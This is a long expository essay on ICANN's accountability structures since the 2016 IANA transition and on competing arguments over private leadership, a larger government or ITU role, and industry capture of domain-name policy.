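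The Board has 30 days to comply with a rejection. If it does not, the Empowered Community can ask for mediation, then bring an IRP, and finally ask a court to enforce the result. It could also start the process of recalling the Board. The budget power is therefore slow to use, and it is probably useful mainly because it gives the Board a reason to settle at the forum or earlier.

### A narrower mission

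The Empowered Community can act against a Board decision because it disagrees with it, but outsiders must point to a rule that ICANN has broken. The most important such rule limits what ICANN may do. The bylaws list ICANN's tasks for names, root servers, addresses and protocol registers, and forbid it to act outside them. CCWG-Accountability described these tasks as enumerated powers. This mission clause also bans ICANN from regulating content, and the Board cannot widen it alone because it is a fundamental bylaw.

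The clause limiting ICANN to its mission has large exceptions. Nobody can challenge the terms of a registry or registrar contract as outside the mission if the contract was in force on October 1, 2016. The same protection covers renewals of those contracts, and newer contracts that stay close to the standard forms of that date. ICANN may also enforce public interest commitments, promises a registry makes in its contract, for instance about who can register names. The working group wanted companies to remain bound by the agreements they had signed. As a result, the clause limits ICANN's new ventures more than its existing business.

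The bylaws also contain general principles. Policy-making must be open and "led by the private sector", a term that here includes civil society, academics, engineers and users, and ICANN must take account of governments' advice. The 2016 changes added a duty to avoid capture and a commitment to respect human rights. The human rights commitment could not take effect until ICANN had agreed how to interpret it, and the Board did not adopt that interpretation until November 2019. The commitment adds no obligations beyond those in applicable law.

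### Reconsideration and independent review

Anyone harmed by a decision of ICANN's Board or staff can file a Reconsideration Request, usually within 30 days. They have to show that the decision contradicted ICANN's mission or policies, ignored important information, or relied on false information. The request goes to ICANN's ombudsman, who has 15 days to evaluate it, and then to a committee of the Board, which makes a recommendation. The full Board decides within 135 days of the request.

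Reconsideration is cheap because ICANN covers the normal costs, and it can correct honest mistakes. But the Board makes the final decision on complaints about itself, can reject its committee's recommendation, and appoints the ombudsman.

The Independent Review Process (IRP) takes disputes to outside arbitrators. ICANN had a version of it before 2016, but people disagreed over whether the panels' findings bound the Board. Now any person, company or group can bring a claim if a breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws has directly harmed them. The Empowered Community does not have to prove harm. The IRP excludes claims about internet addresses, protocol parameters and who should run a country-code domain. According to ICANN, it has also excluded decisions on individual awards from ICANN's grant programme since January 2025.

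Three panellists hear each case. The claimant and ICANN pick one each, and those two pick the third. The panel examines the facts afresh instead of deferring to ICANN's account, but may not overrule a reasonable business judgement by the Board. It should aim to decide within six months.

A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that it suspend a decision while the case continues. An emergency panellist can grant temporary relief, including an injunction, if the claimant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The bylaws do not give the panel the power to award damages or to make a new decision in the Board's place. A company that wins a case over a rejected domain application therefore gets a ruling that ICANN acted wrongly, but may not get the domain.

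ICANN has agreed to treat the rulings as final and binding. The bylaws still require the Board to vote on whether to "affirm or reject compliance", but a vote to reject does not cancel the ruling, and the winner can ask a court to enforce it. If the Empowered Community wins a case, the Board must comply within 30 days.

Legal fees can still keep people from using the panel. ICANN pays the panel's administrative costs, but each side normally pays its own legal fees. A claimant who refuses to take part in good faith in settlement talks beforehand and then loses must also pay ICANN's legal fees. ICANN covers all costs only for the Empowered Community. It has promised to look for ways to help nonprofit groups use the process.

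The bylaws also require a standing panel of at least seven experts, from which the parties would choose three for each case. ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees nominate the experts, and the Board confirms them. Such a panel could build up knowledge of ICANN and make rulings more consistent. The bylaws set no date for creating it, and ICANN did not have it ready in October 2016. For years afterwards, parties chose panellists from outside under a fallback rule. Cases could still go ahead, but a losing party had no full standing panel to appeal to.

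### Regular reviews

Other checks are meant to work without a complaint from anyone. At least every five years, outside examiners should review each supporting organisation, the Nominating Committee and each advisory committee except the GAC, which reviews itself. ICANN must also hold what it calls Specific Reviews on four subjects:

- its accountability and transparency
- the security and stability of the systems it coordinates
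- the effects of each new round of generic domains on competition and consumers
- the directory of people and organisations that hold domain names

The review of new domains takes place a year after each round begins operating, and the other three are due at least every five years. The heads of the supporting organisations and advisory committees choose a team of up to 21 people, and the Board may add one of its own. The team can see internal documents, though ICANN may refuse a request if it gives a reason. The Board has six months to respond to the team's report, and it may reject any or all of the recommendations if it explains each rejection.

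These reviews have fallen behind. The third accountability review team began work in 2019, so another review was due in 2024. The third team had proposed changes to the review system, and by October 2025 the community was still deciding what it wanted. ICANN (2026) asked for comments in February on a proposal to suspend its duty to start Specific Reviews during those discussions. The Board approved a temporary "pause and reset" on May 3, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). A petition against the pause lapsed in June because no second participant supported it, as the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified, so the pause could go ahead. During the pause, ICANN does not have to start the reviews that replaced its 2009 promise to NTIA.

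## The case for private leadership with governments as advisers

Defenders of ICANN agree that private bodies should make decisions about internet names and numbers and that governments should only advise, but they differ about why. Most, including ICANN, US officials and participating companies, say the arrangement works better than the alternatives. Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who campaigned for elected directors in ICANN's early days, cares more about sovereignty. He thinks ICANN's great achievement was to take authority over the root away from states.

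The two camps are often allies. In September 2022 Mueller and six others, including Keith Drazek of Verisign and Jordan Carter of auDA, which administers Australia's .au domain, published a joint defence of ICANN's record since the transition. Drazek, Carter and colleagues argue mostly from results. If an intergovernmental body could run the root equally well, that would greatly weaken their argument but not Mueller's own.

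### The practical case

Two months after the contract ended, Lawrence Strickling, who headed NTIA during the transition, argued in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at the Internet Governance Forum* (2016) that the internet works only through the cooperation of many separate parties, so solutions that governments impose rarely succeed. The people who run the networks also know the most about them.

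The best example is ICANN's first change of the master key behind the root zone's digital signatures. A resolver can use the signatures to check that nobody has tampered with an answer, and every resolver that does so needs the current key. Changing the key is risky because ICANN does not control the resolvers. ICANN planned the change for October 11, 2017, but postponed it by exactly a year after data from a protocol developed by a Verisign engineer raised doubts about whether resolvers were ready. According to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the change then caused only a few disruptions, which better preparation could have prevented. People who ran part of the system had spotted the problem, and ICANN could act on their data without asking any government.

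ICANN changed the key again on October 11, 2026. It announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, Japan's registry.

Defenders also say that one global network needs one set of rules. Governments could agree on one by treaty, but defenders say treaties are too slow. The main treaty on international telecommunications dates from 1988, and when governments met in Dubai in 2012 to revise it, many refused to sign the result. Strickling thought multistakeholder processes were "much better suited to rapidly changing technologies and markets" than regulation or legislation.

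ICANN's record on speed is mixed at best. Its contracts used to require registries and registrars to publish the contact details of people who held generic domain names, which conflicted with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation when it took effect in May 2018. The Board issued temporary rules, and the GNSO then began work on a permanent policy. The GNSO finished the first phase in 2019, but ICANN was still putting it into effect in September 2022. Drazek and colleagues concede that ICANN could have responded more promptly. The quick response also came from the Board, before the community had reached consensus.

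The plan to govern the root servers has taken longer. An ICANN advisory committee first proposed it in 2018, and a working group agreed on a detailed model in February 2026, after six years of work. In October the Internet Architecture Board objected that the model could not hold the operators to account, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. Consensus may still be faster than a treaty, but it can take most of a decade.

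The remaining practical argument is that no single state should be able to use the root for censorship or sanctions. Whoever controls the root zone could delete a country's domain, and every website and email address under it would become unreachable as resolvers' stored answers expired. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country-code domains. ICANN refused on March 2, saying that its mission did not include punishing anyone and that it had "no sanction-levying authority". Drazek and colleagues think ICANN was right to refuse.

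A single government's influence over ICANN had been a reasonable concern. According to a paper from the Internet Governance Project, the policy group that Mueller runs, the Bush administration threatened to keep the proposed domain .xxx out of the root if ICANN approved it. Resolving the dispute took five years, an independent review and the threat of a lawsuit. NTIA may never have refused a change to the root zone, but in this case the government exerted influence by threatening to block one.

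Still, this protection is limited. Governments can order domestic internet providers to block individual websites, and ICANN cannot stop them. Refusing Ukraine's request in 2022 was also fairly easy for ICANN, because Ukraine had no legal power over it. An order under American sanctions law would be harder to resist, and Drazek and colleagues list US sanctions and ICANN's incorporation in California among the problems that need more work.

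### Strickling's account of why the transition succeeded

Strickling called the transition the most successful demonstration of the multistakeholder model so far. He thought such a process works when participants know they will make the decision themselves. If someone else can treat the result as advice, the process is only a consultation, and participants have less reason to compromise. The process also has to be open from the first day, let participants set the agenda and earn enough trust for outsiders to accept the outcome. Government backing can help earn that trust, but the IETF had earned it through the quality of its standards.

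Strickling's example of failure was the NetMundial Initiative. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NetMundial, a conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups took part as equals. The World Economic Forum, urged on by ICANN's chief executive, then set up the initiative to continue the conference's work. The US government supported it, but it never became established. Strickling blamed its top-down design, which had lost it the support of business and the Internet Society.

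Other participants in the transition gave more specific causes at a workshop two days after his speech, according to Digital Watch's *A post IANA transition ICANN* (2016). Steven DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade association, partly credited a political deadline, the end of the Obama administration. Izumi Okutani of the Japan Network Information Center said that people had arrived without fixed positions and that each community had drafted only its own part of the plan. She doubted that the approach would suit negotiations between parties without a shared goal.

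These accounts leave more room for government than Strickling's theory does. NTIA could have rejected the plan, so ICANN's participants did not fully control the final decision. NTIA's veto probably helped, because it gave people who disagreed a reason to settle and gave ICANN's Board a reason to accept limits on its own power. The transition is therefore good evidence that private groups can draft a complicated settlement when a government holds something they all want, but weaker evidence of how they would manage without a government in that position.

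Strickling, with the late opposition in Congress and the courts in mind, also held that anyone who believed in the process should raise objections before consensus. That is a reasonable rule for the working groups, but a lot to ask of legislators who had never agreed to be bound by the groups' decisions.

### What ten years of service can show

The defenders' best evidence is that the transition did not break anything. ICANN (2021) wrote on the fifth anniversary that billions of users would not have noticed it. According to IANA's *Performance*, the staff met 99.5% of their service targets for names from April to June 2026, and all of their targets for numbers and protocols. ICANN's Customer Standing Committee, a committee of customers that monitors the work on names, reported in its *CSC Findings of IANA Naming Function Performance Report* (2026) that the staff met all 64 targets in January.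 In May they missed one, when a technical check took 12.69 minutes instead of ten, but the committee saw no cause for concern.

IANA (2026) also published a survey of 26 community leaders, none of whom was dissatisfied with its support. Leaders had been less satisfied in an earlier survey, and ICANN responded by giving its chief executive the goal of easing IANA's shortage of resources.

These figures are strong evidence against the prediction that the root would become unstable without American oversight. They are much weaker evidence that ICANN's constitution keeps it stable, because the service was already reliable under NTIA. IANA (2026) reported that in the 2025 audits the root's master key passed without exceptions for the sixteenth time in a row. At one audit a year, that run began about six years before the transition. Verisign has edited the root zone file both before and after the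 transition.

Much of the work also happens outside ICANN's control. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the new master key, but the resolvers' operators had to make sure of that themselves. The twelve organisations that publish the root zone have kept it available for decades without the council that ICANN's Board is now considering. Engineers' habits and professional pride may explain the stability at least as well as ICANN's bylaws do.

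Defenders can accept most of this, because their case requires only that the bylaws stop governments and ICANN's own Board from interfering with the people who keep the servers running. That claim is plausible but hard to test, because no intergovernmental body has ever run the root.

ICANN's attendance figures show broad participation more clearly than growing participation. Its June 2026 meeting in Seville drew 1,939 people from 166 countries and territories, 565 of them online (ICANN, 2026). The average since 2020 is 1,880, so attendance has been roughly flat. These counts include ICANN's own staff. Regional turnout depends heavily on where a meeting is held. Only 390 people from Asia and the Pacific took part in the Seville meeting, compared with 1,098 in the previous one, which was in their region. The Seville meeting also drew 212 people from Africa, 121 from Latin America and the Caribbean,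 and 1,216 from Europe and North America combined.

Many governments have joined the GAC. It had 182 members and 38 observers in 2024, according to an article by Sally Costerton, then ICANN's interim chief executive, that accompanies Chan and Alden (2024), *Intelligent governance*.

### Mueller's argument about sovereignty

Mueller recounts the transition in his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary in *New Book* (2025), the transition gradually fulfilled a vision of non-governmental rule that American control had compromised. The vision came from a 1997 policy framework in which the Clinton administration favored private contracts over national regulation. The 1998 White Paper turned that vision into a plan for a corporation.

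In *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), a speech published by the Internet Governance Project, Mueller argued that "multistakeholder" is a poor name for what resulted. As far as he can tell, nobody used the word when the IETF, ICANN and the regional address registries were founded. It came from United Nations meetings in the 1990s, and the internet community took it up between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference where many governments claimed that only sovereign states could make public policy for the internet. Calling everyone a stakeholder made ICANN's challenge to those governments sound milder.

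Mueller thinks this was a damaging compromise. The summit's definition of internet governance gave each group of stakeholders its own role, and gave states the superior one of making public policy. ICANN's supporters had adopted the word "multistakeholder" to defend it, but the same word could now support the state authority that ICANN was supposed to replace. Any UN body can also call itself multistakeholder by inviting more people to its meetings. For Mueller, the important question is who decides after everyone has spoken. In ICANN, he says, mainly non-state actors decide, so he prefers the term "Internet community self-governance".

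Mueller and Strickling agree that consultation alone is not enough, but they disagree about what makes private governance legitimate. Strickling trusts wide inclusion and compromise, with governments among the participants. Mueller thinks this hides real conflicts of interest, which institutions need rules to settle, and ignores that many people lack the time or knowledge to contribute to technical decisions. Strickling hoped to extend the model to other problems, such as data protection, but Mueller is doubtful because domain names were a new resource over which almost no government had authority, while powerful bodies already govern most other subjects.

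Mueller is also much more critical of ICANN's past. In 2002 its second president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. In an interview published as *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future of Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller said that the Board isolated its elected critics before it abolished elections, and that for years ICANN offered comment periods and working groups as a substitute for accountability. He is defending the ICANN that emerged from the 2016 reforms.

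Alexander Klimburg of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies defended the word "multistakeholder" in *The Internet's Two Bodies*, published on CircleID. He argued that discussion can make a decision as legitimate as voting can, and that the US plans for ICANN did refer to stakeholders. The summit's final agreement had also left technical and operational management to the private sector. He warned that if ICANN's supporters dropped the word, less friendly governments would define it for them. Mueller replied in *Why We Need to Discard the Word "Multistakeholder"*, also on CircleID, that the original plan's vocabulary mattered far less than its decisions to give private groups votes and keep governments off the Board.

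Mueller seems right that "multistakeholder" is too broad a description, because it fits both ICANN and a UN consultation and misses the main difference between them. Klimburg may still be right about tactics, since governments that support multistakeholder governance might not join a campaign against their own sovereignty.

"Self-governance" leaves unclear who governs, and taking power from states does not by itself give it to users. Karl Auerbach, one of the directors whom users elected in 2000, commented under Klimburg's article that stakeholder systems put organisations in charge and bury individuals' voices. His complaint also applies to Mueller's internet community. Mueller told Hendrix that participation takes time and money, so specialists and businesses with a financial interest do most of it.

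### Eighteen years of American backing

Private leadership also developed under the protection of a powerful state. From 1998 to 2016, the US government chose ICANN for the IANA work, helped bring .com under contract and resisted calls to move the work to the United Nations. Klimburg finds it odd to describe ICANN as autonomous in those years. Charles Mok argues in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (Mok 2026) that the model owed a great deal to timing, because when it took shape most governments barely understood the internet, today's largest technology companies were small or did not exist, and the United States was willing to hand over what it controlled.

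Mueller answers that American control departed from the plan. The White Paper had called for that control to end by September 30, 2000, and it lasted partly because nobody trusted ICANN to behave. American control also gave other governments their best argument against private rule. This is a good reply to the charge that private rule was always a cover for American power, but it does not show that ICANN could have survived its first decade without American support. Lynn's appeal to governments suggests that it might not have.

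The decade since 2016 is better evidence for the defenders of private leadership, but ICANN is still not independent of the US government. A recent US law on reporting cyberattacks would initially have covered IANA, the root servers, registries and registrars. ICANN had to ask for an exemption, and the Department of Homeland Security was apparently receptive. Mueller praised ICANN for resisting the law, while Klimburg took the exemption as proof that Washington was not trying to control the DNS.

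## The case for giving governments more authority

ICANN's need to ask Washington for an exemption illustrates why some governments want more authority over the root. They regard it as a public resource. Because banks, hospitals and ministries in every country depend on it, these governments think decisions about it need public authority, which a nonprofit in Los Angeles lacks however open its meetings are.

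People who accept this argument want quite different things:

- Russia, China and some other governments want a United Nations agency to have more say over internet names and numbers.
- Brazil accepts a mixed system of governments, companies and civil society, but wants every state to have the same standing in it.
- Some lawyers want ICANN to owe the public the duties that a government agency owes, such as fair procedure, without putting governments in charge.

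India has moved between the first two positions. In 2011 it asked the UN General Assembly for a committee of 50 governments to oversee the internet's technical bodies, with everyone else in advisory groups. By 2015 it had declared its support for the multistakeholder model.

### What governments agreed in Tunis

Russia and Brazil appeal to promises that governments made at the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments could not agree on who should oversee ICANN, so they asked the UN secretary-general to set up a working group. In July 2005 the group's 40 members proposed four options. One was a new council of governments, with others involved, that would take over the oversight role of the United States. A milder option would have strengthened the Governmental Advisory Committee. Weeks earlier, the United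 States had announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone.

The Tunis meeting produced a compromise, the Tunis Agenda. It recognised that existing arrangements had worked well, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, and it set out a role for each group. Authority over public policy was "the sovereign right of States". Companies had an important role in technical and economic development, and civil society had one "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations were to help coordinate public policy, and international organisations were to help develop technical standards.

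This division works only if people can tell a technical matter from a public policy one. Adding .xxx to the root zone was both a routine file edit and a decision about whether pornography should have its own domain. The Tunis Agenda contains no test for such cases and names nobody to decide them. It is clearer about country-code domains, where it bars countries from involvement in decisions about another country's domain. NTIA nevertheless kept its approval step for those domains for another eleven years.

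Governments also recognised a need for "enhanced cooperation", which would let them carry out their public policy roles "on an equal footing" with one another, but would not extend to day-to-day technical work. Under the Tunis Agenda, the UN secretary-general was to start the process by the end of March 2006, and existing organisations were to begin processes of their own. The agenda did not specify a new body, but governments that wanted one read the text as a promise to create it. The United States and its allies thought that better consultation by the existing bodies would be enough. Two UN working groups, which finished in 2014 and 2018, failed to agree on recommendations.

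The summit's one new institution was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting open to everyone. Governments gave it no power to supervise anybody or make binding decisions, so ICANN's critics could use it to discuss who should control the root but not to change who did.

### The review of December 2025

The UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results after twenty years and adopted its conclusions on December 17, 2025. In the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". In the same paragraph, they reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis provisions, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". They also made the IGF a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat and asked it to work on a dialogue among governments, open to everyone else.

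Governments adopted the text by consensus, although several delegations had reservations, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. Both sides then said it supported their position. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) says it reaffirmed the multistakeholder model, while the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, listed support for "a multilateral approach to Internet governance" among its results. The Internet Society's reading is closer to the wording, but governments had agreed only on who should take part, not on Mueller's question of who decides afterwards.

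In April 2026 a group of experts met in New York to discuss the IGF's future and made 68 recommendations, some of them on the role of governments. The group proposed a "Government Dialogue" within existing formats instead of a separate track for governments. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, explained the worry in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review for Germany's registry, DENIC. A separate meeting of governments could in time turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation that negotiates agreements. In June some of the forum's advisers objected to the word "Governing" in the proposed theme for its December meeting in Nairobi because it sounded too much like "government".

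Non-state groups also gained a little influence elsewhere. During the 2025 negotiations, they had failed to get an advisory group for the network of UN agencies that coordinates follow-up to the summit. In May 2026, the agencies created a consultation group of 15 to 20 people from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. Its members can give their views but have no decision-making power.

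### The proposals for a larger UN role

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency most often suggested as an alternative to ICANN or a supervisor of it. It has 194 member states and works under a treaty on radio frequencies, telecommunication standards and development. Since 1998 its members have gradually extended its work to the internet, and one of their standing resolutions concerns the ITU's role in managing domain names and addresses.

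Some governments have tried to go much further. At the 2012 Dubai conference, Russia, China and several Arab states drafted a treaty clause giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but they withdrew it. Russia's recent requests are more modest. Its *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group* (2026), a paper for the ITU's Council, argues that a network that crosses borders needs international regulation, yet no universal international legal agreement governs it. Russia considers an intergovernmental body "the best forum" for discussing what states may and must do, because states are responsible for their citizens' rights and security. It would keep routine technical work separate. It also proposes principles to stop any state from disrupting another's internet or setting rules for the whole network by itself.

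Many governments that distrust Russia could accept that last principle. But the same paper lists "unchecked encryption" as a misuse of the internet that the ITU should consider, on the grounds that it makes it harder for states to protect national security, even though encryption also protects dissidents from those states.

Governments had a chance to change the ITU's role at its Doha conference, which ended on November 27, 2026. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* reported that China had proposed changes to a resolution on governments' part in managing domain names in non-Latin scripts. A group of African countries wanted to amend the process for reviewing the telecommunication treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The ITU announced that 158 governments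 had signed the conference's final acts, but its announcement did not explain how they had settled the internet proposals. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported the next day that the provisional text was open only to authorised ITU users.

One objection to a larger ITU role is that it shuts out people outside government, and the ITU's current practices strongly support this objection. The Internet Society says it can attend ITU conferences only as an observer, with no vote and few chances to speak. It has an interest in the debate, since its subsidiary runs .org under a contract with ICANN, but it describes the voting rules correctly. An ITU working group on internet policy met in January 2026 to discuss, among other things, topics for its "open" consultations, which only member states can join, according to RCC's *23rd Meeting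 of ITU Council Working Group* (2026).

Its other objection is that governments could deadlock. It opposes a new treaty conference because the last one, in 2012, split the membership. Twenty years of argument over enhanced cooperation also suggest this risk. Deadlock would not stop the root servers from answering queries, but it could hold up new domains and rule changes.

Giving governments more authority could also lead to more censorship. The DNS Research Federation, a research group that opposes a larger ITU role, blames "non-democratic governments" for most of the pressure on ICANN. Such governments already censor at home, and with a share of control over the root they might get whole domains abroad removed. Russia's own domains might also be at risk. On March 2, 2022, the day ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke them, 141 governments voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn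 the invasion of Ukraine. Governments that condemn a war won't necessarily vote to cut off a country's websites, but a body of governments would probably have found Ukraine's request harder to turn down than ICANN did.

The governments that want change argue that the present system is already political because it favours one state and its companies. ICANN and Verisign are American, as are nine of the twelve organisations that publish the root zone, three of them part of the US government. This does not prove that the United States abuses its position, but other governments have to rely on its restraint.

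### What it means to be under American law

Brazil made the fullest version of this argument while ICANN's participants were working on the questions left over from the 2016 transition. It did not ask for a UN takeover, and it said that it supported the multistakeholder approach. It also had a grievance of its own, a dispute with the company Amazon over the domain .amazon. In its dissent from the jurisdiction group's draft report, Brazil (2017) reasoned roughly as follows:

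1. Only the state where an organisation is based can enforce laws and court orders against it there. A Brazilian judgment against ICANN has no force in California until an American court recognises it.
2. ICANN counts as a US national because it is incorporated there. It must therefore obey the sanctions enforced by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury.
3. The draft report singled out OFAC's sanctions as a major problem. It did not single out any other country's, and in Brazil's view no other country's sanctions could interfere with ICANN in the same way.
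4. OFAC could exempt ICANN through a general licence, but that would cover only the rules that exist now. Congress can pass new ones at any time, as it did in 1996 with the Helms-Burton Act on dealings with Cuba.
5. ICANN therefore needs immunity from American jurisdiction for its work on names and numbers.

Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to make ICANN hand over Iran's country-code domain, .ir. An appeals court refused in August 2016, mainly because of the harm to other people who relied on the domain. The decision protected .ir, as defenders of the present system can fairly point out, but an American court made it under an American statute, and no Iranian court had the same power over .us.

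Brazil wanted ICANN to have partial immunity. Employment disputes, safety rules and other internal matters would stay under US law, and ICANN would have to build up accountability procedures that no single government controlled. Brazil offered two precedents. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law, has immunity through an agreement with Switzerland. The International Fertilizer Development Center, an American nonprofit, apparently received immunity by presidential decree in 1977.

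### The working group that closed in 2018

The jurisdiction group had collected questionnaire answers and summaries of past lawsuits, which fill much of ICANN's *CCWG-Accountability WS2 Jurisdiction Sub-group Recommendations* (2017). By mid-2017 the group was stuck. The chairs of the wider working group proposed that it stop considering whether ICANN should leave California. Brazil accepted this as a pragmatic way forward, according to Digital Watch's *GAC meeting to discuss CCWG accountability WS2 matters*, while Iran wanted a thorough discussion of limited immunity. Brazil understood that immunity would still be considered in exchange, so it objected when the draft report that October did not recommend immunity.

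Mueller took part in the group and had wanted to insulate ICANN from "the vagaries of U.S. foreign policy". Brazil quoted that phrase in its own support, but Mueller rejected Brazil's solution. In an email to the group, he called the dissenters a tiny minority with unattainable ideas and thought it would be a blunder to ask the Trump administration and a Republican Congress for immunity (Mueller, 2017, *Jurisdiction Subgroup. Draft Report. Statement of Brazil*).

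This was a strong political objection. The American precedent Brazil cited suggests that a president could grant ICANN immunity without Congress. But the same statute lets a president revoke immunity, so ICANN would still depend on American goodwill. An agreement between governments, on the Swiss model, would be more secure but even harder to obtain.

Partial immunity would also be hard to define. Brazil wanted American courts to keep hearing claims about ICANN's internal governance, which might include a suit by the Empowered Community to remove a director. But someone who wins an Independent Review Process case about a top-level domain may also need a court to enforce the ruling, and that case concerns the root. American jurisdiction can restrain ICANN as well as endanger it. In 2020, for example, California's attorney general helped stop the sale of the .org registry.

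At ICANN's meeting in Abu Dhabi in late 2017, some participants thought immunity for ICANN would undo the transition, while others thought it should apply to every country's jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60* reported plans to record that the concerns were legitimate and needed discussion elsewhere. The group closed in June 2018 with recommendations on narrower practical questions, and ICANN's *Final Report* (2018) included the dissent as an annex.

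Paul Rosenzweig, a consultant who also took part, recalled the dissenters as Brazil and several other governments. In *The IANA Transition at Five*, Rosenzweig (2021) described them as wanting complete immunity, which is more than Brazil's statement requested. Before the transition, he had warned the US Senate that hostile governments might gain influence through their new vote in the Empowered Community, but five years later he concluded that this fear had not been warranted. His conclusion weakens the claim that any new power for governments leads to a takeover, though one vote in five gives them little power.

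### Public duties without state control

Joanna Kulesza, a Polish law professor, wants to impose public duties on ICANN without giving states control. In *The Public Interest and the Root* (CircleID, October 2025), she argued that private contracts now govern what is in effect a global public utility. ICANN voluntarily offers applicants from poorer regions financial and practical help to apply for new top-level domains, but they have no right to it. Kulesza would make that help a right, require fair procedure in evaluating applications, and create an independent tribunal or ombuds office that could order binding remedies.

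John Curran of ARIN, the regional address registry for North America, replied in a comment on the article that the Empowered Community already provides outside oversight. But it is little use to a small charity whose application for a domain ICANN has rejected. The charity's better option is the Independent Review Process, so Kulesza was wrong to write that injured parties have only internal review. Even if the charity won its case, though, it might still not get the domain.

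Kulesza also doesn't specify who would impose the duties. If ICANN put them in its bylaws, they would be more promises from a private corporation, enforceable mainly in California. A treaty would bind ICANN more firmly, but governments would have to negotiate it, and they have been unable to agree on their own role since 2003. She suggests tying ICANN's legitimacy to UN processes such as the 2025 review, which would add political pressure but no legal obligation.

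## The case that registries and registrars control their own regulator

The public duties Kulesza describes would fall on ICANN itself. Other critics worry more about the registries and registrars that ICANN's contracts are supposed to restrain. They believe these companies have captured ICANN, meaning that they control the body that makes their rules.

The usual theory of regulatory capture is that companies have more reason than their customers to take part in rulemaking. If a rule adds ten cents a year to the cost of each domain name, a registrar with ten million names loses a million dollars a year, so it can afford to pay someone to fight the rule through years of meetings. A customer with one name loses ten cents and will probably never hear of the rule. Most regulators face this pressure from outside, but at ICANN the registries and registrars also vote on the rules, must usually agree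 to changes in their standard contracts, and supply nearly all of the funding.

Evan Leibovitch, who has long been active in ICANN's user groups, wrote on an ICANN mailing list that its version of multistakeholder governance is "a smokescreen to enable an industry to regulate itself" (Leibovitch, 2025). He exempted the technical work, which he thinks expert committees manage well.

### Twenty votes in two houses

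The GNSO Council approves policies for generic domains. Since a restructuring that ICANN (2009) wrote into its bylaws, the Council has had two voting houses:

| House | Who votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | Three members from registries, three from registrars, one whom the Nominating Committee appoints | 7 |
| Non-contracted | Six members from commercial groups (businesses, trademark owners and internet providers), six from non-commercial groups, one whom the Nominating Committee appoints | 13 |

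A policy needs a majority in both houses. Under the voting table in the GNSO's operating procedures (2011), that means at least four contracted and seven non-contracted votes, with support from at least three of the four groups. A policy that puts new obligations on registries or registrars generally needs a supermajority, which under the table is either six contracted and seven non-contracted votes or four contracted and ten non-contracted. The bylaws now also accept two-thirds of each house, which is five contracted and nine non-contracted votes.

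Suppose a working group recommends that registrars check the identity of every new customer. All thirteen members of the non-contracted house vote for the policy. In the contracted house, the three registry members and the appointee vote for it and the three registrar members vote against, so it passes. If one registry member switches sides, the policy fails because only three of the contracted house's seven members support it, even though sixteen of the twenty voting members across both houses do. The four opponents could also block it by abstaining, because the thresholds count every member of a house.

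The non-contracted house can also block a policy, but it needs seven votes to do so, and neither of its two groups has that many. The groups often disagree. For example, trademark owners want access to domain name holders' contact details, and privacy advocates in the non-commercial group oppose this.

The contracted parties cannot pass anything alone, since even a unanimous contracted house needs seven votes from the other house. The Council therefore gives them a veto but not control. But a veto is most useful to those who like the existing rules, as companies already in the market often do.

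Other commercial interests have objected to this structure. When the GNSO had to decide how to use its vote in the Empowered Community, three drafting team members from the business, trademark and internet provider groups opposed letting the Council vote on the new powers through its two houses (GNSO, 2016).

### What consensus policy cannot reach

The companies' promise to follow future consensus policies covers only certain subjects, which ICANN's bylaws list in two annexes, one for registrars and one for registries. These subjects include the security and stability of the DNS, the way companies allocate names, disputes over registrations, and accurate records of who holds a name. The standard contracts contain similar lists and bar consensus policies from setting the prices companies charge, changing the fees they pay to ICANN, or rewriting the terms for renewing or ending their contracts.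 ICANN's participants call these limits the "picket fence".

The limit has a sensible purpose, since few companies would sign an open-ended promise if their customers and rivals could later vote to halve their prices. But it also means that ICANN and the companies negotiate some of the industry's most valuable terms outside the process in which users and non-commercial groups have votes.

### How ICANN and the companies change a contract

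Some negotiations involve a single company, as with Verisign's contract for .com. To change a standard contract for everyone who has signed it, ICANN needs a global amendment. The thresholds appear in ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024):

- For registries, the companies in favour must have paid two-thirds of the previous year's registry fees. They must also make up more than half of the operators, counted with one vote per top-level domain contract.
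- For registrars, the companies in favour must manage 90% of all registered names, after an adjustment that spreads the voting weight more evenly.

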